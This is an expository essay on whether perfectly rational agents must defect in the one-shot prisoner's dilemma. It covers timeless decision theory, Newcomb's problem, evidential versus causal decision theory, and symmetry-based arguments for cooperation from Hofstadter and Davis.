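# Timeless decision theory and whether perfectly rational agents must defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

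## The game, common knowledge and the question

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without communication or binding agreements. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Orthodox game theory holds that two perfectly rational players will both defect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed, and this was one of his reasons for proposing timeless decision theory (TDT). Under TDT, an agent chooses as though it were determining the output of the abstract computation that its decision carries out. Yudkowsky (2010) claims in *Timeless Decision Theory* that agents who follow this rule can both cooperate under certain circumstances. He presents the result as a formal version of Douglas Hofstadter's older idea of "superrationality",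 which starts from the assumption that equally rational players in the same position will choose alike.

The game dates from 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times to see whether real players would learn to reach the outcome now called a Nash equilibrium. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. A suspect who stays silent cooperates with the accomplice, and one who testifies defects.

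### The payoffs

*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the game these payoffs, with yours first in each cell and the other player's second.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much a player values each outcome, all things considered. For some purposes only their order matters. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for the other player.

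A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If one cooperates and the other defects, that is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator could go from 0 to 2 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 2 to 0.

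Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise each player's payoff from 2 to 3. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that allows one. The players could not do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, or by tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom, because the average of 5 and 0 is 2.5.

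The payoffs in a true prisoner's dilemma already include any concern for the other player, as well as guilt, honour and a taste for fairness. People new to the game often object that a decent person would not want to exploit a cooperator. That may well be true, but then the table above does not describe that person's situation. Suppose the numbers were dollars, and each player valued an outcome by a weighted average of both players' dollars. With a weight of 0.2 on the other player's money, you would value the four outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 2 and 0, and the dilemma would remain. With a weight above 0.4, cooperating would be better whatever the other player did, so there would be no dilemma.

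Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 post that the story of the two criminals fails to convey this because human readers cannot really pretend to be selfish, so he replaced the accomplice with a being whose aims nobody shares. A commenter who teaches game theory replied that textbooks and lecturers nearly always explain the point correctly, but that most students still misunderstand it.

An enforceable contract changes the payoffs much as sympathy does. If a court will take 3 from anyone who defects, defection yields 2 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, so cooperation dominates. Repetition has a similar effect because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and your opponent will cooperate until you defect and then defect forever. If you always cooperate, your expected total is 3/(1 − *d*). If you always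 defect, you get 5 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well when *d* is at least two thirds. Reputation works the same way, except that future partners do the punishing.

In all these cases, defecting now causes a loss later, so even a player who considers only the effects of an act has a reason to cooperate. That reason doesn't apply to a game played once with no later consequences. John Nash made this point to Flood and Dresher in comments on a draft of their results. Sophisticated subjects had not defected in every one of a hundred rounds, but this did not show that defection would be irrational in a single game.

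### What the players know about each other

Game theorists usually assume that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines common knowledge using levels of mutual knowledge. A fact is first-level mutual knowledge if every player knows it, second-level if every player knows that every player knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge if it is mutual knowledge at every level.

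The higher levels can matter a good deal. Suppose that at the end of a barbecue exactly two diners have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face, but everyone can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, and says that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if the other were the only messy one, she would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. Each concludes that she must be messy too, and at the second ring both wipe their faces. Everyone knew before the announcement that someone was messy, but neither messy diner knew that the other knew it, and without knowing this neither could have drawn the conclusion.

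The players in a prisoner's dilemma might have common knowledge of at least three different things, and later arguments depend on which is assumed.

The players may have common knowledge of the rules and the payoffs, but neither can infer from this alone how the other will choose. The dominance argument for defection does not use common knowledge, because a player who knows only her own payoffs can see that defecting gives her a higher payoff whichever choice the other player makes.

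The players may also have common knowledge that both are rational. In many games this rules out few outcomes. In Chicken, where each driver wants to hold firm if the other swerves and to swerve if the other holds firm, all four combinations of acts are consistent with common knowledge of the game and of rationality, including the crash. If the players also have common knowledge of their beliefs about each other's acts, those beliefs must form a Nash equilibrium. The encyclopedia credits this result to Brandenburger and Dekel.

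In a slightly modified version of the dilemma, a player's choice can depend on knowing that the other player is rational. If the second player's payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 5 to 1, defection no longer dominates for her, and she prefers to match the first player's choice. But if she knows his payoffs and knows that he is rational, she can work out that he will defect, so she defects too.

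In these results, "rational" means that a player assigns probabilities to the other player's acts and chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. The probabilities stay the same whichever of her own acts she is considering. Accepting this definition means accepting that a player should not treat her own choice as evidence about the other's, which is one of the points in dispute.

**The decision procedure.** Finally, the players may have common knowledge of how each of them gets from beliefs and preferences to an act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper on the successor to TDT, describes a dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. This assumes much more than common knowledge of rationality, unless there is only one rational way to reason. An argument that begins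 with twins, or with programs that can read each other's code, needs a premise like that before it applies to two players who know only that both are rational.

One can also doubt the standard assumption itself, that rationality is common knowledge. In Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, Basu says the assumption is so pervasive that game theorists rarely state it. He expects it to meet the same fate as the universal set, which early set theorists took for granted until they traced several paradoxes to it. He was thinking mainly of another game, the Traveler's Dilemma. Dropping the assumption would not affect the dominance argument for defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because that argument doesn't use it.

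### Newcomb's problem and two rules of choice

Philosophers have mostly used a different example to argue about whether a player should treat her own choice as evidence. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that you would take only that box.

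| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take two boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates because it yields $1,000 more in each column. But people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one nearly always leave with a million. In a passage that Benford (2010) quotes, Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but they "divide almost evenly" over what it is. Newcomb told Benford that he himself would just take the opaque box.

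The disagreement comes down to how to calculate expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state of the world that would produce it. Choosing the weights is difficult when the states are not independent of the acts. A student who argues that study is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail has forgotten that study makes a pass more likely. The weights have to reflect the connection between act and state, which can be of more than one kind.

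Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on its being chosen. In symbols, where *A* is the act, the *S* are the possible states and *U* is utility:

EDT value of *A* = Σ P(*S* | *A*) × *U*(*A* and *S*)

Here P(*S* | *A*) is the probability of the state given that you perform the act. In Newcomb's problem, if dollars stand for utility and the predictor is 99% reliable for both one-boxers and two-boxers, taking one box has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box.

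Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. One standard formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional statement:

CDT value of *A* = Σ P(*A* > *S*) × *U*(*A* and *S*)

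Here *A* > *S* means "if I were to do *A*, then *S* would be true". Your choice cannot change the prediction, so both conditionals about a full box have the same probability *p*, which is the probability that the box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever *p* is, so a follower of CDT takes both. The two rules differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. They agree in the student's case, because studying is evidence of a pass only to the extent that it helps the student pass.

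Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma can have the same structure, and with the payoffs above it fits exactly. Each player in effect faces a transparent box that holds 2 and an opaque box that holds 3 if the other player cooperates and nothing if she defects. Defecting means taking both boxes, for 5 or 2, and cooperating means taking only the opaque box, for 3 or 0. The other player's act takes the place of the prediction. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, maintain that the two puzzles still differ in important ways, but the same calculations apply to both. If the other player cooperates with probability *p* whatever you do, cooperation is worth 3*p* and defection 3*p* + 2, so CDT always favours defection by 2. EDT's answer depends on how closely the two choices are correlated. If *q* is the probability that the other player does the same as you,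 whichever act you choose, then cooperation is worth 3*q* and defection 5 − 3*q*, so EDT favours cooperation when *q* is above five sixths. With twins *q* is close to one, but people disagree about its value for two strangers who know only that both are rational.

### Must, may, and must not

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first, orthodox claim is that perfectly rational players with common knowledge of the game and of their rationality must defect in a single play. The second is that such players may cooperate, meaning that mutual cooperation is consistent with the assumptions about them. The third is that they must cooperate, which also rules out mutual defection.

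One coherent example of two perfectly rational players who both cooperate would refute the claim that such players must defect. It would not show that they must cooperate, because there might be an equally coherent example in which both defect. Conditional cooperators, for instance, cooperate only if they expect the other player to cooperate in return for their own cooperation. If two of them each expect the other to defect, both defect, and both expectations turn out to be correct. This creates a selection problem, because if both outcomes are consistent with the players' rationality and common knowledge, something else has to determine which one they reach.

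All three claims also concern the act, and it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. Causal decision theorists can grant that someone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should train herself beforehand to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake when she makes the choice. They can likewise agree that two people would do well to become reliable cooperators before they are put in separate rooms, and that each should defect once inside.

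## The case that rational players must defect

The orthodox argument takes only a few lines. You don't know what the other player will do, so you give some probability *p* to her cooperating. If you think she is a saint, you will set *p* near one, and if you think she is a crook, you will set it near zero. The argument assumes that *p* stays the same whichever act you are considering, and that a rational player chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. The two acts then have these values:

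Cooperating: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

Defecting: 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2

If you think she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, for example, your expected payoff is 1.5 from cooperating and 3.5 from defecting. Defecting is ahead by 2 whatever you believe about her, so you should defect. The same calculation applies to her, so both of you defect.

The gap is constant only because of these particular payoffs. In other prisoner's dilemmas it varies with *p*, but it always lies between what you gain by defecting against a cooperator and what you gain by defecting against a defector. Both gains are positive in any prisoner's dilemma, so no value of *p* makes cooperation the better act.

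### Why common knowledge adds nothing

Tilley (1994), in *Accounting for the “Tragedy” in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, points out that rational choices produce mutual defection in this game even if each player knows only her own payoffs. Common knowledge of rationality lets each player follow the other's reasoning and conclude that *p* is zero. But each was going to defect at every value of *p*, so learning the correct value doesn't change her choice.

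Tilley thinks full information matters for another reason. Nobody would find it paradoxical if two badly informed players ended up with an outcome that both disliked. The result is disturbing because it also holds for players who know everything relevant about the game and each other.

For this reason, it is hard to attack the orthodox position by supposing that the players have more information or intelligence. Such changes may alter *p*, but defection is still better as long as *p* is the same for both acts. A critic therefore has to deny that it is the same. Suppose you think the other player will cooperate with probability *a* if you cooperate and probability *b* if you defect. Cooperation is then worth 3*a* and defection 3*b* + 2, so cooperation is better only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than two thirds.

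That is a large difference. If you think she is 90% likely to cooperate if you do and 30% likely if you don't, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 2.9, so you should still defect. The second probability would have to drop below about 23% for cooperating to be better. The proof therefore doesn't need *a* and *b* to be equal, and ordinary resemblance between two strangers may well not be enough to change its conclusion. For psychological twins, *a* is close to one and *b* is close to zero, so cooperating is better.

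### Binmore's objection to arguments from likeness

Many arguments for cooperation appeal to some likeness between the players, which the game theorist Ken Binmore regards as a plain mistake. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he recalls that his mother responded to bad behaviour by asking what would happen if everybody behaved like that. His silent answer was "I am not everybody; I am just me." He accepted that it would be bad if everybody misbehaved, but his own misbehaviour would not make anybody else misbehave. He finds the same error in Spinoza, who argued that if reason recommended treachery to one man it would recommend it to all, and in Kant's instruction to act only on maxims that you would will to be universal laws.

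Binmore rejects an argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma that goes roughly as follows. Two rational players face the same problem, so they will choose alike, and either both will cooperate or both will defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each should cooperate. In his review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls this the "Symmetry Fallacy" and credits it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. He has also called it the "fallacy of the twins". Lawrence Davis defended an argument of this kind in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to Binmore's 1994 book for an extended rebuttal.

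The alleged fallacy is to confuse "we will choose alike" with "you would change if I did". An orthodox theorist can accept that two rational players will choose alike, because she thinks that both will defect. It doesn't follow that if one had cooperated, the other would have too. Two accurate clocks show the same time, but moving the hands of one doesn't move the hands of the other. Similarly, if both players defect because both are rational, a player who cooperated would be making a mistake, and her mistake would give the other player no reason to make it too. The players' likeness is a reason to expect matching choices only as long as both reason correctly.

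Binmore allows that what everybody is doing can sometimes be a very good reason for doing the same yourself, as with driving on the left. When driving, you want to match the others whatever they do, but in the prisoner's dilemma you do better by defecting even if you are sure the other player will cooperate.

Binmore calls the standard analysis of the game trivial, and his view of payoffs helps to explain why. Many economists take payoffs to describe what people would choose, an approach known as revealed preference. In a passage quoted in Giacomo Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Binmore's book *Rational Decisions* explains that writing a larger payoff for defecting against a cooperator just records that the player would defect if she knew the other was going to cooperate. The payoffs against a defector likewise record that she would defect if she knew the other was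 going to defect. Since she would defect in either case, it seems obvious that she should also defect when she doesn't know what the other will do.

But this last step also relies on the other player's act being independent of hers, much as the student's argument against studying relies on her result being independent of her work. Revealed preference determines what a player would do if she already knew the other's act, but not what she should do when she is uncertain about that act and regards her own choice as evidence about it.

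Binmore's objection works well against someone who argues that the other player would change her act in response to yours. It is weaker against a follower of EDT, who need not believe this. She thinks only that if she cooperates, the other player will probably turn out to have cooperated too, and she uses that probability to calculate her expected payoff. A critic who wants to answer her has to explain why she shouldn't use the probability that way.

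### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The philosopher David Lewis defended defection while allowing that the players might be very much alike. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box, which he calls "ratting". Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner does not take his own $1,000.

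The payoffs clearly have the same form as Newcomb's. It is less obvious that a fellow prisoner can take the place of a predictor, and most of Lewis's argument is about this. He begins by arguing that Newcomb's problem depends on your being unable to affect whether you get the million, not on when the prediction is made. A prediction made at the same moment as your choice, or even afterwards, would do just as well if your choice had no effect on it.

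The money need only depend on a process whose outcome could justify a prediction of what you will do, even if nobody makes that prediction. A computer might run the process and trigger a machine that puts the money in the box. Lewis thinks the best such process is a simulation, in which someone makes a replica of you, puts it in a replica of your situation and sees whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. But the most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, such as your fellow prisoner.

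One might object that a fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica. Lewis agreed, but showed that the two conceptions of rationality can disagree even when the replica is poor. He defined the average estimated reliability of a predictive process as the average of two probabilities: that it predicts you correctly given that you take the thousand, and that it predicts you correctly given that you leave it. If *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, EDT recommends leaving the thousand when

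average estimated reliability > (1 + *r*)/2

With Lewis's sums of money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than chance. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, *r* is two thirds and the threshold is again five sixths. The stakes therefore heavily affect how alike the players must be before EDT recommends cooperation. Below the threshold, as Lewis noted, everyone agrees that defecting is rational.

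Lewis thought it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if they were certain that they would decide alike. He reasoned that a prisoner who defects is better off than he would have been if he hadn't, because his partner would have done the same thing either way.

Suppose you face a perfect twin. If both of you defect, you get 2, and you would have got 0 by cooperating. If both of you cooperate, you get 3, and you would have got 5 by defecting. So whatever your twin does, defecting is better for you. EDT instead compares what you can expect from each choice, which is 3 if you cooperate and 2 if you defect. Lewis thought this was the wrong comparison, because you cannot choose what your twin does.

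In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis describes the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem. People who take one box, and who tend to end up richer, see themselves as choosing between a million and a thousand, reasoning that "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". Lewis and other two-boxers reply that the million is either already there or not, so their choice can't affect whether they get it.

Lewis regarded the case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and the case for cooperating with a sufficiently similar partner as the same opinion. If he was right, defection between near-twins is exactly as controversial as two-boxing, and it is hard to see how it could be trivial. This is awkward for anyone who finds defection obvious but would take only one box. The disagreement also matters beyond fantastic examples because, as Lewis remarked, prisoner's dilemmas are deplorably common in real life.

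### A definition on which cooperation is rational

Under the basic definition used by Bonanno, an economist at the University of California, Davis, a choice is rational if it is optimal given the person's preferences and beliefs. This standard is undemanding. In 2011 some followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping sold their homes because he had predicted that the Rapture would take place that May. Bonanno says they acted rationally by this definition, since they believed the prediction and presumably wanted to qualify for heaven. A smoker who wrongly believes he has inherited an immunity to lung cancer also acts rationally in this sense.

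Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She expects 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so she cooperates. Her choice is rational by the basic definition. Anyone who disagrees has to say what is wrong with her beliefs. Economists do not usually call preferences irrational, but people do criticise beliefs, for example for lacking evidence or contradicting a law of nature.

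To identify the belief at issue, Bonanno uses a formal model of what players choose and believe. A basic model contains a set of possible states and specifies, for each state, what each player has chosen and which states each player considers possible. This isn't enough to determine whether a choice is rational, because it leaves out what a player thinks would happen if she chose something else. Bonanno therefore adds a function that gives the states she would consider possible, supposing she performed a given act.

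He can then state the premise that the orthodox proof needs. Let *K* be the set of acts that a player thinks the other may be choosing, and let *K*(*x*) be the set that she would consider possible on the supposition that she herself did *x*. The premise is that

*K*(cooperate) = *K*(defect) = *K*

Supposing that she acts differently should not change which acts a player thinks possible for the other. Bonanno's version concerns only which acts are possible. For probabilities, the corresponding requirement is that *a* and *b* both equal *p*. The player who expects the other to match her choice violates it, because she thinks that the other will cooperate but would have defected if she had defected.

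This premise is easy to overlook because the usual definition of rationality in game theory already contains it. Robert Aumann's definition, which Bonanno restates without probabilities, counts a choice as rational unless the player believes that another would have been strictly better. It evaluates both acts using her actual beliefs about the other player. Hyun Song Shin adopted this explicitly as an axiom in 1992. In 2004, Eduardo Zambrano proposed evaluating both acts using the beliefs she would have if she switched. Oliver Board's "causal rationality" (2006) evaluates each act by what she believes the other player would do if she performed it. The definitions compare as follows for a player who cooperates.

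| Definition | Beliefs used to value cooperating | Beliefs used to value defecting | Can cooperating be rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | Those she has now | Those she has now | No |
| Zambrano | Those she would have if she defected | Those she would have if she defected | No |
| Board | What she thinks the other is doing | What she thinks the other would do if she defected | Yes |

Aumann's and Zambrano's definitions can disagree in other games, but both rule out cooperation here. Each uses the same beliefs to value both acts, and defection is better whatever those beliefs are. Board's definition lets the beliefs differ between the acts, so cooperation can be rational. Board proved that his definition coincides with Aumann's exactly when the independence premise holds.

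Board's "causal" definition permits cooperation because it depends on what the player believes would happen, and she may be wrong. In Bonanno's example, a player cooperates because she thinks that the other would defect if she did, when in fact the other would have cooperated anyway. He compares her to someone who needs hot water and turns on the tap marked "hot", which is perfectly rational if they don't know that the labels are switched. Conversely, a player who unknowingly faces a computer that copies her choice would get 3 by cooperating, but she can rationally defect if she believes that her opponent will defect whatever she does.

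So CDT's recommendation to defect depends on the player's belief that her act has no influence on the other player's.

### How defenders justify the premise

The usual justification is that such a player is correct about the game. Tilley lists the independence of the players' choices among the assumptions that define the prisoner's dilemma, although he notes that writers don't always state it. William Harper, in a passage that Bonanno quotes, says that causal independence is part of the idealisation built into a table of strategies and payoffs. Robert Stalnaker explains that one player's choice cannot influence the beliefs or actions of the others. Each player chooses without knowing what the other has chosen, so a player who thinks that switching would make the other switch misunderstands her situation.

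This is a strong reply to anyone who believes in such an influence. But causal independence is a fact about the game, and deriving the premise about beliefs from it requires a further assumption. The assumption is that when a player supposes that she acts differently, she must hold fixed everything that her act does not cause. CDT requires her to deliberate this way. A follower of EDT can agree that neither player influences the other and still reject this assumption.

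Supposing that a player acts differently always means changing something else as well, and logic alone doesn't determine what. Take a rational player who chooses the best reply to what she expects the other player to do. To imagine choosing otherwise, she must either keep her expectations and imagine being irrational, or stay rational and imagine having different expectations. The principles of coherent belief revision that Bonanno discusses allow either.

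The language people use when deliberating does not obviously favour the orthodox side either. Bonanno agrees with the philosopher Keith DeRose that someone who is still making up her mind will say "if I leave at four I will not be stuck in traffic". Saying "if I were to leave at four" suggests that she has more or less ruled out leaving then. Lewis had associated the "if I do" form with one-boxers. An orthodox theorist therefore cannot just assume that "if I were to" is the proper form for a decision, though this doesn't show that the one-boxers are right.

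Bonanno himself doubts that rational belief requires the premise. Game theorists readily accept that a third player can expect two others to act alike without thinking that either influences the other. In Aumann's example, the two may have gone to the same business school. The third player doesn't know what the school teaches but expects that it taught them both the same thing. Wolfgang Spohn has argued that a player may likewise think that her own act and the other player's have a common cause. Bonanno concludes that the cooperator's beliefs may be implausible or far-fetched but are "not necessarily irrational".

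A defender of orthodoxy can answer that the third player is only predicting what the others will do, and their shared schooling is excellent evidence for that. But a player who went to the same school and is deciding how to act wants to know what her act will cause, and her act won't change what the school taught the other player. This answer is decisive if one accepts CDT. The dominance proof can't persuade anyone who rejects CDT because of such evidence, since the proof assumes from the start that *p* stays fixed.

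## The argument from symmetry between rational players

Anyone who defends cooperation in a single play has to explain why a player's estimate of the other's act should depend on their own act. Anatol Rapoport's explanation, from the 1960s, was that reason must recommend the same act to both players, and both do better if that act is cooperation. Binmore calls this argument the Symmetry Fallacy. Rapoport later won a computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with TIT FOR TAT, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, as Hofstadter (1983) recounts in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Those matches lasted 200 rounds, so his victory is not evidence for or against the symmetry argument, which concerns a game played once.

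The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a more careful version of the symmetry argument in two papers, in 1977 and 1985. In *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Reiner (1995) describes it as an attempt to show that reason prescribes cooperation under certain conditions.

1. Both players are rational.
2. Both players know this.
3. Rationality prescribes one act for one situation, and the two players are in the same situation.
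4. So both will perform the same act, and the outcome will be either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.
5. Each player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
6. So rationality prescribes cooperation.

Step 4 is powerful if it means that a player can ignore the unequal outcomes. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* lists three arguments for defecting: mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, defection has the better worst case, and defection strictly dominates. Howard considers dominance the most powerful. All three arguments rely on the payoffs of 5 and 0, which occur only when the players choose differently. Without those payoffs, a player has only to compare 3 for mutual cooperation with 2 for mutual defection.

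### Hofstadter's superrationality

Hofstadter reached the same conclusion in his *Scientific American* column of June 1983 by comparing the game to arithmetic. If a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California each divide 507 by 13, both will get 39 without influencing each other. Hofstadter thought that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, since otherwise reasoning would be a matter of taste. So if reasoning alone settles what to do in the prisoner's dilemma, either all rational players will cooperate or all will defect, and the only remaining question is which of these is better for the individual player.

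Hofstadter anticipated the objection that one player's choice can't change another's. He thought you should cooperate even if the others' answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes. If you were all solving the same arithmetic problem and you corrected your answer from 49 to 39, you would change your mind about what the other envelopes contained, without imagining that the figures inside had changed. He accepted the orthodox conclusion that a player should defect if she regards her decision as independent of the others' decisions, but he thought she would be wrong about the independence.

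Hofstadter called a group of reasoners "superrational" if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. Superrational players take into account that they belong to such a group, and Hofstadter believed that they would cooperate. But defining such a group does not show that perfectly rational players belong to it. An orthodox theorist could also accept that the players know all this about each other and still expect both to defect, so the case for cooperation has to rest on the argument's premises rather than on the definition.

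### What the players must know

Premise 2 needs to be stronger than it looks, because the argument requires common knowledge of rationality. To infer that the other player will do the same as you, you have to know that she is in the same situation, including what she knows. You know that she is rational, so you must know that she knows you are rational. She must likewise know that you know she is rational, and you must know that she does. The same reasoning then applies at every further level.

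Reiner's critique concentrates on this part of Davis's argument. He cites a paper by the logician Jon Barwise on three views of common knowledge. One view builds it up level by level, as above. Another defines it circularly, as a fact that includes everyone's knowing that very fact, and Hofstadter's definition of superrationality resembles this. Under the circular definition, the players don't have to work through infinitely many thoughts, but they still can't infer from it which act is rational. Even with complete common knowledge of rationality, each player knows only that the other will act rationally, which means defecting if defection is rational.

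### Must reason prescribe one act?

Rationality does not always require one particular act. If someone offers you a choice of two identical banknotes, you can rationally take either. This doesn't give an orthodox theorist much of an objection to the symmetry argument, because she thinks that rationality does require defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The argument's premise is more doubtful for someone who thinks that rational players may either cooperate or defect.

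Suppose one player expects her opponent to match her choice, but he thinks their choices are independent. She cooperates and gets 0, while he defects and gets 5, yet both are rational by Bonanno's basic definition. To exclude such a case, Davis must assume that rationality requires two people with the same evidence to have the same beliefs. Hofstadter would probably accept this, since he thought reasoning was as objective as arithmetic, but many people who regard themselves as reasonable disagree on the same evidence.

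It might also be rational to act with a certain probability. Hofstadter's example was the Platonia Dilemma, in which an eccentric trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people who can't communicate. Anyone may claim the money by telegram, but nobody gets it unless exactly one person does. If the same act is rational for everyone, either all twenty send a telegram or none does, and they get nothing. Hofstadter's solution was for each of them to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number came up. This gives about a 38% chance that exactly one person sends a telegram. The players all follow the same rule but can act differently, so the step from "same situation" to "same act" fails.

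The prisoner's dilemma used here survives this complication. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, independently of each other, each can expect

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 + *p*

This is highest when *p* is one, so players who must share a rule do best to cooperate for certain. Hofstadter did the same calculation with slightly different payoffs and reached the same answer. But the answer would change if exploiting a cooperator paid 8 instead of 5. The expected payoff would then be 2 + 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest when *p* is two thirds. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but by the symmetry argument each player should defect with probability one third. Cooperating for certain is the best shared rule only if mutual cooperation pays at least the average of the exploiter's and victim's payoffs.

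*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan, 2015) formalizes this reasoning as the co-action equilibrium, an alternative to Nash equilibrium. Players in symmetrical positions choose the strategy that is best on the assumption that all of them adopt it. The mathematics follows easily from that assumption, but it is still an open question whether a rational player should make it.

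### Choosing between the equal outcomes

Suppose the players are certain to choose alike. Each may then seem to be choosing between a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from an online forum, makes this inference about players who reason extremely well but not perfectly. Both know that one can't cooperate while the other defects, so the essay concludes that they can choose only between the two outcomes in which they act alike.

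Bonanno describes the usual reply, which distinguishes what a player thinks will happen from what is causally possible. You may be certain that you won't drive off a bridge on your way home, partly because you know what would happen if you did. You would lose that reason if you refused to consider anything you were sure wouldn't happen. A causal decision theorist says a player must likewise consider the unequal outcomes even if she is sure they won't occur, because nothing would prevent them if she acted differently.

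The "or" in step 4 raises a further difficulty. If reason prescribes only one of the two acts, perfectly rational players can reach only one of the two equal outcomes. The other is as impossible for them as the unequal ones. We list both because we haven't yet worked out which act reason prescribes, but our not knowing doesn't make both outcomes available to the players.

In Hofstadter's arithmetic example, the schoolgirl knows before she does her division that she and the boy will get the same answer. Promising them each a prize for writing 49 would give her no reason to think that 507 divided by 13 was 49. She would still have to do the division. Hofstadter's players seem to skip that step when they decide what reason prescribes by asking which shared answer pays more. He recognised part of the difficulty, since he called it completely misleading to tell the players to take their pick.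 He also observed that a player should expect the others to share her conviction, whether she is convinced that she should cooperate or that she should defect.

A defender of Davis can reply that the comparison with division is unfair. The quotient doesn't depend on what anyone expects, but the best act in a game usually depends on what the other player will do. While you are still deliberating, you don't know which act is rational, but you can be confident that the other player will reach the same conclusion as you. Several philosophers whom Bonanno cites think that people can't already have a view about what they will choose while they are deliberating. In Isaac Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both remain open to you until you decide.

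This seems to me the most that symmetry can provide.

This reply gives a follower of EDT sufficient reason to cooperate, because she can then be certain that the other player will choose as she does. A follower of CDT can share that certainty and still defect.

Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green asked what "identical" players would have to share for the unequal outcomes to be causally impossible as well. Bonanno explains that they added the laws of nature to the usual model of what players choose and believe. In their model, it can be certain that two players will choose alike even though the laws of nature would allow them to differ. Shared preferences, information and reasoning ability might guarantee only this. For the unequal outcomes to be causally impossible, it must be causally necessary that the choices match, but neither choice may cause the other, since the players are supposed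 to act independently.

Bicchieri and Green suggested that both conditions could hold, as in the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen thought experiment in quantum mechanics, where measurements on two separated particles give correlated results although neither particle sends the other a signal. They concluded that this sense of "identical" may be coherent but is open to dispute. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't establish such a connection, so Davis's premises are too weak if two strangers need one before they can disregard the unequal outcomes.

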